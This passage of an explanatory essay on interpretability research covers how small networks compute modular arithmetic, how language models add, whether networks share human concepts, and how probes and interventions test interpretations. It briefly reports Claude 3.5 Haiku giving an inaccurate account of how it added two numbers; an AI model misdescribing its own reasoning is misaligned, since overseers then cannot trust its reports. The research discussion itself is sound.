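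One intervention gave a result that only the coset account predicts. A unit that turns negative numbers into zero can't distinguish a negative total from a total of exactly zero, so the network needs extra units to recover the lost information. Taking the absolute value of the total instead should make each unit a cleaner detector. When the researchers made that change, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. In another intervention, reversing the signs of the numbers from both shuffles did no harm, while reversing only one set reduced accuracy to zero. Matrix multiplication would also give this result, because two minus signs cancel, so this test is less decisive.

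Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). The matrices in these networks move a small set of points onto one another. For shuffles of four cards, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron. The shuffles that take one given corner to another form a coset, so both teams had described part of the same arrangement.

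Wu and colleagues tested their explanation unusually strictly, by turning it into a program that examines a network's weights and guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying all 14,400 inputs. For 45% of the networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times faster than checking every input. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. But the program could not guarantee 95% accuracy for the other 55% of the networks, even though the networks are tiny and mathematicians completely understand the task.

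### One method behind the variants?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

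The theorem does not apply directly to 59 or 113, which are prime and so can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle. In the table for 5 + 4 modulo 7, the first circle gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the second to 2, 5 and 6. A third circle, with every angle tripled, would give positive scores to 0, 2 and 4, leaving the correct answer, 2, as the only number in all three groups.

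This account predicts how many circles a network needs. If a network picks *m* frequencies at random for a dial with *n* numbers, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction *δ* of the maximum score, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(*π*/*δ*) − 1)

For a 50% chance of a lead of one quarter, this gives 7 frequencies when *n* is 113 and only 10 when *n* is 1,130. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks on dials of many sizes, and found that the number of frequencies grew about this slowly. They could also replace units with sums of waves in networks of one to four layers, usually without losing accuracy. Many of the deeper networks that Zhong and colleagues could not classify therefore probably use waves too.

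Networks with a single hidden layer and no adjustable representation of their inputs use nearly all the available frequencies. Adding either another layer or an adjustable representation reduces the number to a handful, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Whether the clock and the pizza count as one method or two depends on what someone wants to predict. The difference matters a great deal for finding the sums a network is most likely to get wrong, because only the pizza has trouble with numbers opposite each other on a circle, but it doesn't matter for estimating how many circles the network will use. In general, an explanation that covers more networks tends to give less detail about each one.

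Networks that multiply modulo a prime also use wave methods, although they first seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a different method that was harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent disorder to the way researchers had analysed the networks. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, you can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁹, just as people multiplied with logarithm tables and slide rules. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 5 × 4 = 20 leaves 6 when divided by 7. Once the researchers labelled each number by its exponent, they found that the networks use a few frequencies and add on a circle.

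A representation may look messy only because nobody has found the right way to describe it, so we should be slower to call a network disorganised. But a researcher who tries enough descriptions may find one that makes almost anything look tidy, which is a good reason to insist on testing descriptions by intervening on the network.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes similar waves in a very different kind of network, an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. It also combines the waves using trigonometric identities.

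### How does a language model add 36 and 59?

Language models learn ordinary addition from their training text. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the total while a parallel path used the 6 and the 9 to work out the last digit. Suppose the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer must be 95.

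When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the column method, including the carried 1. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59 but an incorrect account of what the model had done. One plausible reason is that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to produce totals by a separate route. (Whether networks can describe themselves more accurately in other cases is a larger question.)

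The two methods can lead to the same mistake. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model whose rough estimate is too low, say between 78 and 87, also gets 85, because that is the only number in the range that ends in 5. An examiner who saw this error might think the model had forgotten to carry, just as people took Clever Hans's near misses for a pupil's mistakes. If the estimate were too high, the model could get 105, which a pupil would not get by forgetting to carry.

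In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose that language models represent numbers on a helix, shaped like a coiled spring. A number's position along the length of the spring gives its size, and its position around the coil repeats at regular intervals, such as every ten numbers. In the model they studied most closely, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two inputs into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn this into an answer. At some layers, a helix described by nine numbers fitted the model's activity better than a general-purpose summary that used 27.

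They found helices for the sum in three models, and took them as compelling evidence that all three use the clock method. The helices are good evidence that the models represent the total in this form, but weaker evidence about how they compute it. The pizza method also represents *a* + *b* as a point around a circle, but the point is nearer the centre when the inputs are opposite each other. Comparing sums with the same total could help tell the two methods apart. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, 2 and 7 are opposite and 4 and 5 are neighbours. If a model relied on the pizza method on this circle, it should represent the last digit of 32 + 47 more weakly than that of 34 + 45, although both sums equal 79.

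Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models have no general procedure for arithmetic and instead use a "bag of heuristics", a phrase researchers also applied to the Othello network. Each heuristic belongs to a unit that promotes answers with a simple property, such as lying within a certain range or containing a certain pattern of digits. Some of the researchers' labels for these units are rather loose. They labelled one unit, for example, as promoting results between 4 and 6 and the pattern 005. The three answers it promoted most, 5, 005 and 05, fit this label, but the next seven included 948 and 324, which don't.

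The three accounts of arithmetic are more compatible than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to a range gives the rough size of the answer, and one that responds to a pattern can give its last digit. A helix contains both kinds of information, and so do the two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As with the Othello network, the local rules might also be how the model carries out a tidier calculation.

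The two explanations still imply different results when researchers intervene on the model. If the model depends on separate heuristics, disabling one unit should mostly damage the sums its rule covers. If it depends on a helix, moving its activity a tenth of the way round the ten-number circle should raise the last digit by one, whichever numbers it is adding. Both could hold to some degree, and the question would then be how far each one holds before it fails.

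None of this work explains a language model's arithmetic as thoroughly as researchers have explained a network that adds modulo 113. They replaced most of that network's units with formulas and checked the result on every possible input. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

### From small networks to large ones

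The arithmetic networks show that training can produce a method that nobody designed and few people would think of, but that people can explain, test and use to predict mistakes. They don't show how often this happens. Researchers chose these tasks partly because they expected to be able to explain the results, and the explanations still took a lot of manual work. Stander and colleagues found their project difficult even though they had every possible input, a small network and a well-developed mathematical theory of the task.

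An explanation of one network also applies only partly to another. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks differed in how many matrices they learned and which ones, and some of the matrices were more complicated than necessary. The researchers concluded that networks may share general principles while their particular parts vary more or less arbitrarily. Later work has disputed that the networks multiply matrices, but the variation among them doesn't depend on that interpretation. To predict how a second network would respond to damage, a researcher would have to look inside it as well.

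Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried to test whether two networks use the same method without first identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If the two networks use the same method, the internal activity of one network's variant should resemble the other network's activity about as closely as it resembles that of the network it was made from. A score of 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison. To check the test, they built transformers that each used one of six known methods to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs that used the same method scored high, pairs that used different kinds of sorting averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01.

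They then applied the test to language models completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Models from the same family mostly matched, with average scores of 0.73 within GPT-2 and 0.92 within Pythia, but the average score between the two families was only 0.13. A Pythia model with 160 million weights seemed to use the same method as one with 2.8 billion, so researchers could learn how the large model does this task by studying the small one. They could not assume from studying GPT-2 that Pythia works the same way, even though both can complete the sentence.

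This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about large models from small ones, but the test relied on earlier studies to identify which parts of each model mattered, and the largest model had fewer than three billion weights. The test also compares methods without explaining them, so someone still has to explain at least one network in each group. For addition, researchers could draw on trigonometry and group theory, and they recognised the clock because mathematicians already knew the identities it uses. They have no comparable list of methods to look for in most of what people ask language models to do, such as judging whether an argument is sound.

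## Do more capable networks come to share human concepts?

When researchers have no list of methods a network is likely to use, their chances of explaining it depend partly on whether it uses the same concepts as people. The most capable networks should be the easiest to explain if networks' concepts become more like ours as they improve, but each generation will be harder to understand than the last if their concepts become less like ours.

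### Utterly alien, or mostly translatable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the pessimistic view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He writes that an AI does not think in the concepts people use, and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Even in GPT-3, he expects people would find almost nothing that translates well into human thinking if they could see what the network's numbers represent.

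The AI researcher John Wentworth expects something close to the opposite, and calls this view the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* quotes him as saying that, for most systems, the information that matters at a distance is far simpler than the system itself, and that these simple summaries are the concepts people typically use. A litre of water in a kettle contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, but someone across the kitchen needs only its volume and temperature to predict how much tea it will make and whether it will scald. Under the hypothesis, many different kinds of mind will also learn to use roughly the same summaries.

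Wentworth argues that short summaries of a system must often be enough, because otherwise science could not work as it does. A chemist who had to follow every molecule would never finish an experiment. This is a good reason to think short summaries exist, but a system can have more than one. For example, a cook needs to know the temperature of water, while a plumber needs to know its pressure. A network that performs a new kind of task might therefore need a summary that people have not needed before.

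One reader of Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which introduced the idea, objected that languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently, even though human brains are nearly identical. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. But an English speaker can learn that distinction in a minute, so different concepts are not much of an obstacle when they can be translated briefly.

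Wentworth also considers the length of the translation. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he sketches a simplified world in which nobody can translate human concepts into an AI's internal language at all. He says the realistic version of the worry is a translation so long that people would need great precision to get it right. A translation as long as the network itself would help nobody, but the one for networks that multiply modulo a prime was short, because researchers only had to label each number by its exponent.

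Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10–20%. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks even an AI that tried to follow instructions could not do so reliably, because human words would not correspond dependably to anything inside it. He thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would then be a reasonable estimate.

Yudkowsky's comment under Wentworth's post is milder than his list. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions, and the least in concepts about the AI's own workings, such as "easy to understand". An AI that never experiences effort might lack that concept and instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them. He allows that a translation might be found even then. Another commenter, Martin Randall, noted that this is far from "utterly alien",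 though people also tend to be more careful in conversation than in a polemic.

The milder claim is more useful because it makes different predictions for different subjects. But it may understate how much of a language model's environment consists of people. Several commenters made this point about human values, which depend on what goes on inside people, as does any good prediction of what people will do. Lucius Bushnaq added that a predictor would benefit from representing even the values that people profess but don't act on, because people use them to describe themselves. He compares this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. By the same reasoning, a language model predicting which textbooks reviewers will call difficult would benefit from the concept "easy for people to understand", whether or not anything is easy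 for the model.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument about the order of training. Language models begin by learning from a vast amount of human text, so they need to grasp what people mean by "honesty" before developers start to shape their behaviour. Natural selection could not have aimed early humans at the goal of spreading their genes, because nobody had that concept yet. He adds that interpretability researchers often find features they recognise, while admitting that this evidence suffers from serious selection effects. (A researcher who finds a feature that makes no sense is less likely to publish a picture of it.)

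Yudkowsky, in his list, answers arguments of this kind by saying that words are only a trace of human thought and that the processes underneath never appear in any training data. He and Carlsmith could both be right. Claude 3.5 Haiku can explain carrying the 1 but adds in another way. Similarly, a model might share the concept of honesty but work out what is honest by unfamiliar means. It might also have the concept without acting on it, and Carlsmith himself thinks current AIs may well have strange motives.

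Carlsmith also suggests that being human-like effectively means behaving well in new situations, as people would. That is a reasonable standard for someone who mainly wants safe behaviour, but it can't settle whether a network's concepts are the same as ours. The horse Clever Hans gave many different questioners the answers they expected to arithmetic problems by reacting to their body language.

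### Why might different networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. A photograph and a sentence are like two shadows of the same event, and a network trained on enough photographs might learn the same model of the world as one trained on enough sentences.

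Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why more capable networks might come to share representations. Each task a network must do rules out some representations that would have worked for the others, so fewer work for many tasks than for one. A larger network can implement more solutions, so it is more likely to find the best one, if one exists. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should stop large networks from using their extra capacity to become needlessly complicated.

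This is a serious answer to the argument that many different computations fit the same training data, because fewer should fit as the data and tasks grow. But more than one may still fit, just as the two Picbreeder networks drew the same skull using different computations. The remaining computations also may not include the ones people use, since a computation that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person.

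The hypothesis has a mathematical version for one common kind of training, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from random moments. In an idealised world, the best such network gives two observations *a* and *b* a similarity of

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ] + a constant

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together. Suppose forks make up 1% of observations, knives make up 1%, and the probability of the two together is 0.5%. The ratio is 0.005 / 0.0001 = 50, whose natural logarithm is about 3.9. For two unrelated objects the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

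Huh and colleagues suggest that two networks will agree only to the extent that the kinds of data they are trained on share information. If every event produced exactly one photograph and one sentence, and no two events shared either, forks and knives would occur together as often in sentences as in photographs, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. But thousands of different photographs fit the sentence "a dog on a beach", and Huh and colleagues concede that an image could hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

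### What a score of 0.16 means

To test the hypothesis on real networks, Huh and colleagues gave a vision model images from Wikipedia and gave a language model their captions. For each of 1,024 image-caption pairs, they listed the ten other pairs with the most similar activations in the vision model, then did the same for the language model. If four pairs appear on both lists, the score is 0.4. The overall score is the average over all the pairs, so two networks whose lists always match score 1, and two unrelated networks score about 0.01.

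Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, meaning the two lists of ten shared fewer than two items on average. This is about 16 times the score expected by chance, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the ones that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike. Longer captions raised the agreement between images and text, as one would expect if short captions leave out much of the picture.

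Older experiments with model stitching give a different sort of evidence. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, training only a simple connection between them. If the combined network still does its task well, the later layers must be able to use what the early layers provide. A neighbour score can't show this because it measures only which items have similar activations, not whether the network uses those similarities. Stitching has worked between vision models trained on different images, and even between a vision model and a language model.

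### Does the agreement hold up?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 items are too few to show more than rough agreement. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make, so the two models' matches can differ even though both are reasonable.

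Koepke and colleagues compared one vision model with one language model by measuring the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two had in common. The score was 0.135 with 1,024 items to choose from, but fell to 0.008 with 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 items looked up. The larger collection is a much harder test, since ten items are roughly the nearest 1% of 1,024 but less than a millionth of 15 million. Yet pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections this large. Agreement between images and text also held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the larger collections instead of the nearest ten items.

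Vision and language models may represent a photograph differently because its caption omits details, such as the pose of a car. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between the two kinds of model, but the gain levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. The researchers then ranked all pairs of photographs by how far apart each network placed them, and measured how well the rankings matched. The agreement between a vision model and a language model was only 51–58% of that between two vision models.

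They conclude that networks trained on images and on text share broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Within single ImageNet classes, where only fine detail separates the photographs, agreement reached 77–85% of the level for two vision models, higher than the figure for all the photographs together. The comparison isn't exact, because two vision models may also agree less within a class, but it suggests that the networks share more detail than the fall to 0.008 implies.

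Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued in 55 newer and stronger language models. It did not continue when they measured capability with tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The 2024 trend line predicted the new models' agreement with vision models less accurately than guessing the same average for all of them. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. The vision models all came from one family, so they might be the reason the trend did not fully continue, rather than the language models.

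In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a different problem: some measures of agreement rise with network size even when the networks have no structure in common. If a layer has many units and researchers test it on few images, some of its activations will match another network's by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the larger networks' best match will look better by chance alone.

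They correct for this by shuffling the captions so they are paired with the wrong images, finding the best match again, and repeating this many times. The score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed is set as zero on the corrected scale. If the real score is 0.60 and that threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between the language models' ability and one common measure of agreement on the overall arrangement of the items from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure that counts shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks come to agree on which items are close together, but not on the larger arrangement or on the distances. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbours are again the nearest 1%, so the remaining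 agreement is still about broad categories.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Their measure of neighbours was local and ignored distances, while their measures of the overall arrangement depended on distances. You, Jang and colleagues therefore built a measure of the overall arrangement that ignores distances. For each network, they connected all the items using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two networks had in common, regardless of length. After the same correction for chance, more capable models still tended to share more links.

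This is evidence that networks agree on more than each item's closest neighbours, but much of the measure still depends on those neighbours. The shortest set of roads connecting all the towns always includes the road from each town to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the roads join nearest neighbours.

You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared roads to match, and found that this weakened both the agreement and the trend. They gave each shared road a weight of

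e^(−|ln(*d*₁/*d*₂)| / *τ*)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller *τ* is stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 when *τ* is 1, but only 0.00007 when *τ* is 0.01, a setting they call moderate. Two networks could agree rather well about distances and still score almost nothing at that setting. The result rules out a very close match, which even a supporter of the original hypothesis might not have expected from today's networks.

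All these studies find that networks trained on images and networks trained on text agree, at least about which things are broadly alike. They don't establish what the networks are converging towards, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus on this.

### Comparing networks with people

None of these scores compares a network with a person, and networks can resemble one another because they represent things that people don't perceive. For example, two networks that both relied on the faint patterns behind many adversarial examples would score as more alike without being any closer to human concepts.

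Networks might also converge for reasons that have little to do with reality. Huh and colleagues mention that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, and favour designs that suit the available computer chips. If developers had made different choices, their networks might have converged on something else.

Colour allows one of the more direct comparisons between networks and people. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding by Abdou and colleagues that language models trained only on text represent colours at distances that closely match how different those colours look to people. They also got roughly the same arrangement from the colours that tend to occur together in photographs. A model can therefore recover part of the structure of human colour vision from text alone. But people who see colour wrote that text, so it is unclear whether the model has learned about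 light or about human vision, though either would be enough for someone who wants to understand the model.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they could make sense of the features in six vision models. Two were supervised models, which learn from labels that people supply. The other four were foundation models, which developers train for general use. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

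A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a layer's activations using only a few features from a long list. They then chose the features that mattered most when each model classified a fixed set of 559 images. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it.

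Some participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature would be active. The researchers scored each click out of 100, with a spot of average activity scoring 50, the chance level. For example, if the average falls at the 70th percentile of activity in the picture, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from the average to the top and scores 75. Other participants described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Software then measured how well the descriptions fitted the photographs (chance is about 0.19) and how much different people's descriptions resembled each other.

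The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | Pointing score | Description fits images | Descriptions agree | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
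| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People did much better than chance with every model, which is evidence against the idea that these networks are completely alien to us. But all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of about the same size, which was worse at classifying images. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located worst, so feeling that one understands a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether one does.

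Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well people understood a model's features and how well the model classified images, divided a scene into its parts, or grouped the parts of an object. The correlation between classification and the pointing score was −0.48 (*p* = 0.333). They describe interpretability and task performance as largely independent.

Six models are too few to support that description, because a correlation among so few has to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. All six correlations with classification and scene division were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77, so the data are also compatible with a fairly strong tendency for better models to be harder to understand. (The study reports these as rank correlations, but some of its values, such as 0.91, are impossible with six models unless some are tied. They are probably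 ordinary correlations, which a single unusual model can change a great deal.) The study is still a good reason not to assume that better performance will make features easier to understand.

The comparison may also favour the supervised models. They learned from human labels, so their features may well be easier for people to name. The researchers also chose the features that mattered most for sorting images into ImageNet's classes, which people devised. A foundation model might have clear features for things that matter little to that task, and this test would have missed them.

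Two other properties correlated with interpretability. People understood features better when the activity was concentrated in a small part of the image, perhaps because they could see what to point at. DINOv3's training encourages such local features, and it scored more than eight points higher than DINOv2 on the pointing test. People also did better with models that more closely matched human judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, made no clear difference. Whether a model relied on the same parts of an image that people look at also mattered little. These findings are tentative too, because they are based on only six models. The result for broad similarity was significant on one set of human judgements but not on another.

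Such tests are also easy to get wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues used an earlier method to compare nine models. People looked at example images for a feature, then chose which of two new images also activated it. When Colin and colleagues replaced the useful examples for two of those models with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for the first model and 53.6% for the second, apparently by eliminating the wrong answer. The first model had originally scored higher, at 83% to the second's 80%, but it exceeded its new baseline by 23 points, compared with about 26 for the second.

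### Which concepts, and in what sense?

The evidence for shared concepts is strongest for describing and predicting the natural world, where Yudkowsky's later comment expects them. Networks have learned something like human colour space, and they group many kinds of object as people do. There is much less evidence about actions. Huh and colleagues note that robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world and that they have not seen the same convergence there. The experiments on images and captions do not test concepts about a network's own workings, such as effort or ease.

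Huh and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to systems that do many tasks well. A specialised network may do better with shortcuts, or with representations that have little to do with reality outside its task. We can therefore infer little from the success of a general language model about the concepts in a network that only predicts protein structures or plays chess.

The experiments mostly test whether representations are familiar. They don't test consistency, meaning whether a network relies on the same representation when the question changes, because a neighbour score compares the activations for each item only once. The Othello networks that often failed to treat identical boards alike in new tasks are a reason not to assume consistency. Agreement between networks doesn't make them intelligible either, since two networks could share an arrangement that nobody can explain. Experiments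 like Colin and colleagues' are more informative about intelligibility, because people have to predict what a feature will do in a picture they haven't seen.

Even where concepts overlap, the overlap may not include the distinctions people most need. A forager using a network to identify mushrooms from photographs can be fairly confident that it groups mushrooms together, as she would, but less confident that it distinguishes a field mushroom from a death cap by gill colour and the shape of the base, as her guidebook does. It might use the grass in the background, or some detail of the cap that is a better sign than any in the book, and she couldn't determine which from a neighbour score.

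## How can people check that an interpretation of a network is right?

Suppose a researcher examines the forager's mushroom network and reports that it recognises death caps by their white gills. Field mushrooms have pink or brown gills, so this would be reassuring. But the report could mean any of these things, each stronger than the one before:

1. A probe can read gill colour from the network's activations.
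2. The network uses gill colour to reach its answer.
3. An account based on gill colour is enough to reproduce the network's answers.
4. No rival account does as well.
5. The account also holds for mushrooms unlike the ones the researcher tested.

The forager needs the last claim because she will photograph mushrooms that nobody has tested. Researchers can test all five claims, but an interpretation can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason.

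### Reading a quantity out

To find out whether a layer represents gill colour, a researcher trains a probe on the layer's activations for some photographs and tests it on others. But a powerful probe may have learned to recognise gills itself, from activations that still contain most of the information in the photograph. It may also have memorised its training examples.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for memorising called a control task. In a study of language, researchers give every word an arbitrary label and keep it wherever the word appears. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorising words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large probe is 97% accurate at telling nouns from verbs and 93% accurate on the arbitrary labels. Its success with nouns and verbs is then poor evidence about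 what the network represents. A smaller probe that scored 95% and 60% would be much better evidence. Researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be, because the right choice depends on how networks store information, which is what the probe is supposed to reveal.

A control task also doesn't help when a network has only kept its input. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, studied this problem in networks that combine uncertain evidence. For example, someone might judge a box to be 10 cm wide by touch and 12 cm wide by sight, with sight deserving three times as much weight. The best estimate is (1 × 10 + 3 × 12) / 4 = 11.5 cm. To combine this estimate correctly with a later measurement, she must also remember the total weight of 4. A fully probabilistic representation would include how likely each possible width is, which statisticians call the posterior.

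The networks received signals from two groups of 50 simulated nerve cells and learned to estimate the quantity those signals encoded. A probe could recover the posterior from the networks' hidden units. An earlier study had gone further by freezing a network of this kind and attaching its hidden layer to a larger network that received a third signal. The larger network combined all three signals as well as possible, which suggested that the frozen part represented its own uncertainty.

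Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer just copies the input, would pass both tests. The copied input contains everything needed to calculate the posterior, so the probe or the larger network can do the calculation. They call the mistake of crediting the hidden layer with this calculation the readout fallacy.

They therefore added a test that the copycat fails. Many different signals lead to the same posterior, so if a network has replaced its input with a posterior, a second probe should be unable to reconstruct the input. In the networks that combined two signals, the second probe could reconstruct the input about as well as from the copycat. Other networks, which tracked a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements, discarded some of their input, but much less than the ideal method would, and the posterior became harder to read from them during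 training.

A network could store a posterior and keep its input as well, so this doesn't quite prove that the networks had no posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also checked whether a linear probe, which can do very little calculation of its own, could read the posterior. When the networks combined two signals about one quantity, the linear probe could read the posterior from them, but it could also read it from the copycat. When the networks had to add two quantities, the linear probe did worse than a powerful one, and the gap was about the same after training as before. The probes that reconstructed the input were also deliberately powerful, so they may have found some detail that the rest of the network couldn't practically use. Still, anyone who reports that a probe can read gill colour from a network should say how well the same probe reads it from the photograph.

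### From readable to used

A network can represent a quantity in a convenient form and still not use it well. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a task in which every relevant quantity is known exactly. In each round, a small network sees four records, each adding an amount to one of five totals. Only the first total matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low one turns it off, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the chances that the next round's first total will be low, middling or high, and these chances depend on the switch.

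After training, a linear probe could read the first total on 97–98% of new boards, up from 26–37% before training. Accuracy on the four totals that the task didn't need fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. The network's average error was tiny, but on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, its predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25, as they would be if it had the switch in the wrong position.

Tsiokos concludes that "knowing" a quantity covers five separate achievements. The results in the table come from different versions of the experiment, each with three networks.

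| Achievement | What it requires | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | A probe can read the quantity | The first total is readable on 97–98% of boards |
| Computation | The network can output the quantity exactly | Networks trained to report all five totals got them all right on 79–84% of boards |
| Access | The quantity reaches the prediction | Connecting the reported totals to the prediction cut misread boards from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39 |
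| Preservation | The quantity survives further training | One more training step, on prediction alone, cut exact answers from 1,555 to 393, 5 and 518 |
| Reliable prediction | The final answers are right | Even with exact totals supplied, one network in three met every criterion |

The form of the information also mattered, which the probe results alone would not have shown. The networks misread 0, 0 and 2 of the 24,435 boards when they received the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, and 317, 121 and 10 when they received the same totals as plain numbers.

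These networks have only about 40,000 weights, and the work covers a single family of tasks. The experiment on access shows that a network does better when someone connects the totals to its prediction, but it doesn't show how the original networks reached their predictions.

### Changing the activations

Interventions give more direct evidence of what a network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes between using them to test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient. The component is necessary if removing it (ablation) makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if its activity is enough to bring the behaviour back.

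Researchers test sufficiency with activation patching. They might run a language model on the unfinished sentence about John and Mary, which should end with "Mary", and save its activations. They then run the model on a sentence with different names, which gives it no way to work out "Mary", and overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones during this run. If the model now answers "Mary", that component carried enough information to restore the answer.

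Both tests can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with experiments on the brain. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one region in zebra finches, the birds' song broke down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later parts of a language model may compensate for the disabled part, to a degree that varies with the input.

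Showing that a component affects a network's output doesn't show what the component does. A radio goes silent without its battery, but the battery doesn't tune in to the station. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

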